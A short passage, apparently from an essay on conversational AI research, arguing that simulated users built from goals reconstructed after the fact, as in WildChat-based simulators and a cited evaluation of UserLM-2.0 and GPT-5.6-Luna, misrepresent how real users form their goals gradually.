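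Users' half-formed goals tend to disappear when researchers prepare the data. Suh and colleagues had a language model read each finished WildChat conversation and summarise what the user wanted, then gave this summary to the simulated user at the start. Kreyssig and colleagues reconstructed goals in much the same way in 2018. If someone asks for help with a speech and realises only in the fourth message that it should be funny, the simulated user wants a funny speech from the start. An assistant trained with such users gets no practice in helping people work out what they want.

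The same difficulty affects tests of whether a simulated user stays on task. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* reports that, on seven-part tasks, UserLM-2.0 conveyed 79.4% of the content and a prompted GPT-5.6-Luna conveyed 78.0%. The omitted content counts as an error because the simulated user received all seven parts in advance. A person who had thought of only five parts when the conversation began would have had a good reason to leave out the other two.
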